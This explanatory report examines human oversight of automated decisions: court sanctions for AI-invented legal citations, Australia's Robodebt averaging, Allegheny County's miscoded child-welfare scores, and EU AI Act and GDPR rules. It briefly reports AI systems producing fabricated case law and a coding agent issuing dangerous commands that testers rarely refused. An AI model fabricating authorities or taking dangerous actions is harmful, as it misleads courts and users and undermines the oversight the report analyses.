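American courts mostly apply rules that predate AI. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Some courts have added requirements. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use for all filings but decided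 against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned.

English courts also rely on existing duties, but Sharp's judgment sets a fairly high starting point for penalties. Under it, a public reprimand alone will rarely be enough, and referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate. A lawyer who knowingly submits false material can face contempt proceedings, which carry up to two years in prison, or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

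In Australia, a Supreme Court of New South Wales practice note that took effect in February 2025 bars lawyers from using generative AI to write affidavits or witness statements, and these documents must state that it wasn't used. Lawyers may use it for written arguments, but they must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, and they can't rely solely on AI to do so. The three rounds of AI review in the Flycatcher case would not have met that standard. After a solicitor gave a court a list of invented cases, Victoria's legal regulator barred him in 2025 from running his own practice and required him to work under supervision for two years.

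Disclosure rules can help judges decide which filings to examine more closely, but they work only if lawyers know and admit that they used AI. Forey, by her own account, would have had nothing to disclose. A lawyer who signs filings without reading them can sign a certificate the same way, and LoDuca had already sworn that his filing was true. A rule requiring a working link to each case in a public database would be harder to satisfy without checking that the cases exist, but it would not address real cases that are misrepresented.

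### Whether sanctions change behaviour

Willison had hoped that the publicity around Mata would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Instead, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The increase doesn't prove that sanctions failed, because AI use also grew and nobody knows how many lawyers would have filed invented cases without the threat of punishment.

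Some lawyers repeated the mistake even while a court was considering how to punish them. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a brief opposing sanctions for AI-written filings again contained invented citations. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for a US campaign group filed a corrected brief with more fake cases. These are extreme examples, and lawyers who started checking citations after a warning don't appear in the news.

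The size of the penalty may matter less than whether lawyers think it could apply to them. Among entries for American lawyers that record a sum, the median is $3,000. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of costing a lawyer that much, an average of $150, while looking up the citations takes two hours that the lawyer could bill at $300 an hour, or $600 in total. Checking isn't worthwhile if the penalty is the only risk. If the lawyer also stands to lose $50,000 in reputation and future work, the average cost of skipping the check rises to $2,650, well above the cost of checking. But a lawyer who believes the chance is zero won't check, whatever the penalty. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

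Courts also tend to punish what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In a 2026 case, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that her sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served, after he noticed before a hearing that cases he had cited were invented, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. Lighter sanctions for candor encourage lawyers to admit errors quickly, which saves courts and opponents time, but they also give lawyers less reason to check before filing.

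Courts sanction whoever signed the filing, which does little to address the causes of poor checking. The supplier of the tool is not a party to the case and pays nothing. Haringey Law Centre told the court that it had little public funding and a very large caseload, and Forey said she had been extremely busy and unsupervised, although her chambers disputed this. People without a lawyer file most of the invented cases. They have no licence to lose, and they often use AI because they can't get legal help.

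It is still reasonable to hold lawyers responsible. They can check a citation more easily than the supplier can, and reading the cases they cite was part of their job long before AI. Sharp's instruction to heads of chambers and managing partners also extends responsibility to the people who control training and supervision. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a Delaware case, a court found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

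Automated checks could also reduce the reliance on individual vigilance. Charlotin has built an automated citation checker, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. If research tools or court filing systems ran such checks on every document, they could stop most invented cases before a judge saw them, including those submitted by people without lawyers. Someone would still have to read the real cases to see whether they support the argument.

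## Officials deciding benefits and child-protection cases

The lawyers who filed invented cases could have checked them in minutes, but officials may be unable to check or overrule an automated system's result. Their agency decides what information they can see, how long they have for each case and whether they can reach a different decision. The people affected can't choose a different agency, and often don't know that a computer was involved.

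Two programmes show how much human oversight matters. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed officials from most decisions and raised a huge number of false welfare debts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave wrong risk scores to staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect, but many of their decisions still fitted the scores they should have seen.

### How averaging created false debts

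Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing the earnings people declared with the pay their employers reported to the tax office. According to an overview by the 2022–23 Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), if a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It then recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average was high enough to reduce the benefit.

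Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. At illustrative rates, the benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. She truthfully declares no income and receives the full amount. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight.

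| While she is on the benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$375 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$175 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,275 |

With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, she would face a demand for about A$2,500 although she owes nothing.

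Income averaging is reliably accurate only for people with steady earnings. Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government had no excuse for assuming steady earnings, since its own departments held data that contradicted the assumption.

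Robodebt used a simple rule, not machine learning. Carney thinks even calling it automated decision-making is a stretch, because it mostly removed the human investigation from an existing data-matching process. The rule was consistent in Rabanser and colleagues' sense, since the same inputs produced the same debt every time. Nobody needed to understand a complicated model to find the fault, so oversight should have been unusually easy.

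### How the human checks disappeared

The department had matched its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but a discrepancy used to be only the start of an inquiry.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the strongest signs of overpayment | 20,000 letters a week after the full launch in September 2016 |
| Who resolved a discrepancy | A compliance officer, who checked the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient, usually online |
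| If the recipient couldn't explain it | The officer could require pay details from the employer | The system averaged the employer's figure |

The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on Robodebt working with few staff. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

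In effect, the scheme left the checking of each debt to the person accused of owing it. Recipients had to disprove a debt with evidence of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so recipients who suspected a mistake couldn't see where it was.

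In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. If people with false debts responded at the same rate as everyone else, this step could have caught at most 40% of the false debts. The share was probably lower, because some recipients logged on and confirmed a correct yearly figure without any warning that the system would average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

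Outside bodies didn't stop the scheme either. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal left averaging out. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the system met legal and policy requirements. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission classed both as serious corrupt conduct but didn't refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal trial. It cleared four other people.

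Tribunal members caught the error and set aside some people's debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, few other recipients could learn from them.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government backed down only in November 2019, while settling a Federal Court case about the legality of averaging. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total it had to repay or write off at A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

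### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, a call screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have had help from a statistical model that uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to enter care or the family is to be reported again. The model converts its highest estimate into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for entering care is 18 or more, the screener sees a "mandatory" flag and needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

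After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been entering zeros in place of some of the model's inputs. The fault created a rare natural experiment, because researchers couldn't ethically have shown screeners wrong scores on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners saw and did. Most of the displayed scores were right or close, but some were far off.

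| Displayed score | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag that should not have appeared | 57% |
| 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, all other cases | About 30% |

Screeners rejected 43% of the wrong flags, compared with 34% of all flags. They handled scores that were too low much better. Among families who should have had a mandatory flag, screeners sent roughly the same share for investigation whatever the display showed, even when the score for entering care was more than 12 points too low. When a score was too high but outside the top band, screeners showed little sign of correcting it.

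The screeners paid some attention to the tool. They still sent about 45% of all calls for investigation after the launch, but among cases that met the mandatory threshold the share rose from 58% to 71%. The investigations also give some support to the screeners' judgement. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 band, social workers accepted for services more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

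The study can't show exactly how well screeners corrected errors, because a recalculated score is still only a prediction. Some scores also changed because the records changed after the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations produced some of those changes, the screeners would appear to have spotted risks that only came to light later. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

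The screeners could also have reached the right decision without noticing that a score was wrong. They could have judged the case from the call and the family's records, then given the score less weight because it didn't fit. They made many individual decisions well this way, but the study doesn't show that they discovered the fault.

### What the screeners had that Robodebt lacked

The screeners had information that didn't come from the model. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values when the model was using zeros. Under Robodebt, the recipient or a former employer had the payslips that would have shown a debt was false, and the department had largely stopped asking employers for them.

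Screeners also made the decision themselves, and could set aside even a mandatory flag if a supervisor agreed. The Robodebt software followed fixed rules. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that these rules stayed in place until someone changed them. Staff who saw a problem had little power to act on it. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions in which some frontline workers claimed that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal.

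The screeners' third advantage was that they had time to look through a family's records before deciding. Robodebt sent as many letters in a week as officers had previously reviewed files in a year, and no department could have investigated that many cases by hand without many more officers.

These advantages may not be enough. The doctors and students in the heart-sound experiment could also overrule the system, but they still followed many wrong recommendations. However, they had only one recording to go on, whereas the screeners had several sources of information and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect this experience mattered and ask whether staff who start work after a tool arrives would do as well. Their study looked back at one deployment, so it can't separate the effects of experience, information, authority and time.

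### Overrides that correct errors but add unequal treatment

Overrides can make decisions more accurate overall and still leave one group worse off relative to another. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 families in each of two equal-sized groups, and officials are quicker to overrule the flag for families in group A. More families in group B will then remain wrongly flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
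|---|---|---|
| Families the system wrongly flags | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong flags that officials reject | 60 | 20 |
| Families who face a needless investigation | 40 | 80 |

The officials have removed 80 of the 200 errors, so an agency that looked only at the total would call the review a success. Neither group is worse off than before, but the system alone treated the two groups alike, and now families in group B are twice as likely as those in group A to face a needless investigation.

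Officials could, without meaning to, scrutinise advice less when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence and tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands. They found no general automation bias: people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, so replacing the algorithm with a human adviser may not prevent selective adherence. A later experiment with civil servants didn't find this pattern, but it took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful. The evidence that officials themselves adhere selectively is therefore mixed.

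Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the ratings more often, which added to the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, the share of cases that screeners sent for investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county adopted the tool. Screeners' willingness to follow the mandatory policy didn't appear to depend on neighbourhood poverty. These are averages, so smaller differences between groups of families could still exist.

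### What an override rate can show

An agency can easily count how often its officials override a system, and it may offer that rate as evidence of oversight. But a low rate can mean either that the system is rarely wrong or that officials rarely check its output. Two agencies could therefore have the same rate even if officials check carefully in only one of them.

| Per 10,000 decisions | Agency A | Agency B |
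|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 1,500 |
| Wrong results that officials override | 180 | 180 |
| Correct results that officials override | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong results that get through | 20 | 1,320 |

Officials at agency A catch 90% of the AI's errors and those at agency B catch 12%, but nobody could detect this difference from the agencies' override rates. An auditor would have to check a random sample of the AI results that officials accepted, or plant errors and see how many the officials catch.

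A high rejection rate is no easier to interpret. Allegheny screeners rejected 34% of mandatory flags overall and 43% of the wrong ones. If every correct flag called for an investigation, the rejections would have done more good than harm only if at least half of them were of wrong flags. For that to happen, about 40% of all flags would have had to be wrong, which is unlikely when most scores were right or close. But some rejections of correct flags were probably sound, because screeners also had to consider the call, any recent investigation and the staff available, and 56% of investigations after the tool arrived ended without the county accepting the family for services. Comparing the rejection rates for right and wrong flags is more informative than the 34% figure, and it was possible only because the county admitted the fault and shared its data.

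In November 2025, Australia made a tool compulsory for deciding how much support older people receive at home. Human assessors collect the information, but the tool assigns the level of funding and the assessors can't override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Many people who asked to be reassessed because their health had declined received a lower classification than before. The Ombudsman began an investigation, and the health department told a Senate inquiry that it had received 834 requests for internal review.

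That figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate. Many people who were wrongly classified may not know they can ask for a review, or may be too ill to try, and some of the 834 may have been classified correctly. As with Robodebt, the arrangement relies on the person affected to find the error. Here, though, a trained assessor has already met that person and may know the result is wrong.

### Who takes the blame

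Keeping an official in the process can also give an agency someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system. The title compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and managed it.

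One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that set off the chain of failures.

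Robodebt only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants 'lost their way' and broke rules* (2024) reports that a government inquiry found some senior officials had given junior staff unsustainable amounts of work and then deflected accountability. That resembles a crumple zone inside the department. But the Royal Commission and the anti-corruption commission concentrated on ministers and senior officials, who had far more control than the staff processing debts. The two officials found corrupt had chosen to mislead people, so blaming them wasn't misplaced. Recipients suffered most from the scheme's presumption of fault. The penalty, for instance, presumed that they had failed to report a change in income. But they weren't operating the system, so the idea doesn't describe their position.

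The Allegheny screeners had real control over their decisions, so they would deserve some responsibility for bad ones. But the tool showed them a score without the inputs behind it, so they couldn't see when the software had entered a zero for, say, a parent's criminal record. If a screener had trusted a low score and a child had been hurt, the public might well have blamed the screener for closing the case, making them a crumple zone for the software's error. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report this happening, and the county's openness about the fault made it harder to blame staff for the errors.

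Fear of blame can also give officials a reason to accept flags that look wrong. Rejecting a mandatory flag puts the disagreement on record and involves a supervisor, while an official who accepts it can point to the policy. Allegheny screeners still rejected a third of mandatory flags, which suggests that they didn't expect punishment for disagreeing.

### Australia's reforms after Robodebt

The Australian government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It agreed to consider a legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. The Royal Commission also wanted agencies to publish the rules and algorithms they use so that independent experts could examine them.

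Carney tests the reforms by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality. He doubts that the old safeguards would have ended such a scheme without a change of government, because only the courts stopped Robodebt, and they did so on a point of law. He concludes that individuals now have adequate ways to challenge a wrong decision, but the reforms do much less to stop an agency repeating the same error in other people's cases. People may still be unable to find out how an automated system reached its result.

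A 2026 government bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, proposed letting computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that it would make automated decisions harder to review, iTnews reports. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported in August that the bill had passed.

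Other members of parliament have tried to restore human control. By July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill that would make the aged-care tool support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not voted on it. In September an independent member, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and, with some exceptions, leave discretionary judgements to people, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that her bill was still before the lower house in November. The government finished consulting on its own framework in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft.

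## European Union law on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, although these rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions made by computer alone. The AI Act regulates how companies build and staff a system, while the GDPR gives rights to the person a decision affects, so an organisation can comply with one and still break the other.

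The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended for use in a sensitive area, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. The high-risk category also includes AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. General chatbots and coding agents are normally not high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

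### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A 2026 amending law seems to have left this wording unchanged, since the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, shows no amendments to it.

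Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a stop button. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For example, a provider might tell an employer to have recruiters assess each application before they see the system's score.

The article then lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do. Earlier cases suggest how hard each of these is.

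| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence of difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Only 6 of 48 heart-sound participants mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse |
| Remain aware that they may rely on it too much | AI-trained doctors still scored lower when some of a chatbot's advice contained planted errors |
| Interpret its output correctly | Written explanations made laypeople less accurate when the AI was wrong |
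| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag |
| Interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt | Testers refused a coding agent's dangerous command only 13.6% of the time |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "enable" overseers to do a list of things, such as understand the system's limitations and override its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A system with a clear manual and a working override button might meet most of these requirements even if its overseers rarely caught an error. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, so whether such a system complies depends largely on how strictly courts and regulators interpret "effectively".

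The AI Act has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

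The more independent the two checks are, the more the second person adds. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%, but if the second person simply trusts the first, the figure stays at 30%. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes two kinds of second review in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The second reviewer can either check the first one's decision or judge the case without knowing it. According to the paper, the latter method reduces the first reviewer's influence. Even then, mistakes about faces are unlikely to be fully independent, because the software has picked out the person in the database who looks most like the suspect.

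The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exemption could remove the second check where people most need it.

### Accuracy, staffing and the new dates

Article 15 requires high-risk systems themselves to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle (activeMind.legal, *Article 15*). In the earlier formula, Article 15 should lower the error rate p, and oversight should raise the catch rate q.

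The EU AI Act doesn't say what level of accuracy or robustness is appropriate. It only tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

Providers must also declare their system's accuracy, but this figure describes the system alone, so employers can't tell from it how accurate decisions will be once recruiters have reviewed them. The figure could also mislead overseers when conditions change, as the advertised accuracy seems to have done in the heart-sound experiment.

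The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are closer than Article 14's to what the Allegheny screeners had and Robodebt's staff lacked, though they don't mention time. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

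All these duties were due to apply to hiring, credit and similar systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Used in a listed area, such as hiring, education or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by then, for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

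Other systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore start selling a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

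One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general duties into technical specifications. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The Commission requested standards in May 2023. They were still unpublished when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in early 2025, and the Omnibus still cited delays in July 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14, 15 and 26. Until standards or guidelines settle what "effectively" requires, a provider has to decide for itself and risk a regulator disagreeing.

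### When a signed decision is still automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Organisations might hope to avoid the article by having an employee sign off each decision.

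The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline. It argued that the details were a trade secret and that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

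The Court held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

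A nominal sign-off is a weak defence against a finding that a decision was automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier read the GDPR to mean that a decision can be automated even if the person responsible has real power to depart from the system's score, provided that the score was decisive in practice. They conclude that a company with trained overseers who know about automation bias could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under the GDPR.

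The Court didn't define "strongly", and the case concerned a score from an outside agency, so lenders that calculate their own scores, or whose staff also look at other evidence, can't be sure whether the ruling applies to them. The rate at which staff agree with the system doesn't resolve this uncertainty. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but like an override rate, this figure doesn't show how carefully they checked. A lender could get better evidence by giving its staff copies of the same loan files with different scores attached. If changing the score nearly always changed the decision, whatever else was in the file, then the decision depended mainly on the score.

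Human involvement does not guarantee good oversight. A loan officer who overrides scores on a whim makes the lender's decisions less automated but probably worse. Where the exceptions for contracts or consent allow an automated decision, the person affected can demand that a human review it, but that reviewer may also defer to the system.

People affected by an automated decision may be better placed to find an error if they can see how the system reached its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as poor. The Court held that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but showing how different personal data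 would have changed the result may be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

An explanation would have helped the people who received Robodebt notices, which didn't explain how the debts were calculated. With an explanation, someone can spot a wrong income or an old address. It is less useful against discrimination, because one applicant can't see how the system treated the other applicants.

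### A duty to make people aware

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention to psychology but doubt that the duty will achieve much as written. The duty requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, not to reduce it, and the trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that people who know about the bias can still follow wrong advice. A provider could read the duty as requiring only a warning in the manual, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, since oversight has to be effective, a provider must find out whether its measures work.

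Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty to raise awareness of automation bias should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls many of the other causes, including workload, training and who does the job. Article 26 requires deployers to use competent staff but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read it together with Article 14, so that deployers have to raise awareness too. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could reply that lawmakers would have stated such a duty if they had intended one.

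The third difficulty is proving that automation bias affected a particular decision. A rejected job applicant might show that the system was wrong and that the recruiter agreed with it, but the recruiter could have reached the same conclusion alone. In the simulated consultations described earlier, more than two thirds of the physicians' errors that matched the assistant's might have happened without its suggestion. Researchers detect automation bias by comparing groups of decisions, so they can't identify it from a single decision.

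Rerunning the decisions as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review. Timestamps, for example, could show that a recruiter spent four seconds on each application. That would be good evidence of careless review, though not proof that a particular applicant lost an interview because of it.

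The Act also does not address the opposite error, algorithm aversion. A provider worried about liability could design a system that encourages people to overrule it, which would raise the false override rate along with the catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this to keep people in charge. Some of the resulting harm would fall on people whose correct results an overseer changes.

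Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and some systems can avoid that classification. A hiring or credit tool, for example, isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions. One condition covers tools that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides before launch whether its tool qualifies. Automation bias is a reason to doubt such claims, since a tool meant only to support a decision can still determine it, but the exemption doesn't address this bias.

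### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies do harm by making flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about a system's errors by pointing out that an official has the final say. If the official defers to the system and someone is harmed, the agency and the supplier can blame the official, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

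The EDPS agrees with much of this diagnosis. It warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system and lists other mistaken assumptions about overseers, for instance that they have the authority to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

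Another assumption is that overseers share the law's aims. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training these people to notice the system's mistakes wouldn't help if they found those mistakes acceptable.

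Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't let oversight substitute for a good system. Article 15 applies whether or not anyone reviews the output, and Article 14 mainly addresses the risks that remain. This is a fair answer to part of Green's objection, but a provider could still argue that a lower level of accuracy is "appropriate" because a person checks every result. Overseers also correct some serious errors, as Allegheny's screeners did when scores were far too low. Green's proposal would allow for such cases, since an agency could present evidence like Allegheny's.

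Other proposals would keep human overseers but add safeguards in case they fail. The EDPS sets out a proposal by Laux (2023) under which organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate its supervisors, have several people share decisions and publish the results of testing their oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier call empirical testing a potential "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They suggest that standards should at least refer to the current state of research, so that requirements change with the evidence.

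### Testing the oversight of a hiring system

Hiring systems fall under the December 2027 deadline, according to National Law Review. An employer might use one to recommend which applicants to interview and let its recruiters overrule any recommendation. A checklist would confirm that the override button works, the recruiters have had training and the manual mentions automation bias. Records could show that recruiters open the applications and take a reasonable time over them. These checks are necessary, but they don't show whether recruiters catch the system's errors.

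To find out, the employer could have independent assessors judge a random sample of 1,000 past applications against the job's written criteria, without seeing the recommendation or the recruiter's decision. The figures below are illustrative.

| Per 1,000 applications | System alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected | 60 | 65 |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 40 | 17 |
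| All errors | 100 | 82 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 91.8% |

Review improved accuracy, so it was worthwhile by the earlier formula. But the recruiters mostly stopped unsuitable people from getting interviews, which saves the employer time. They rescued 15 of the 60 qualified applicants whom the system had wrongly rejected, but turned away 20 whom it had rightly recommended. Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and with review, 65 qualified people lost their chance of a job instead of 60.

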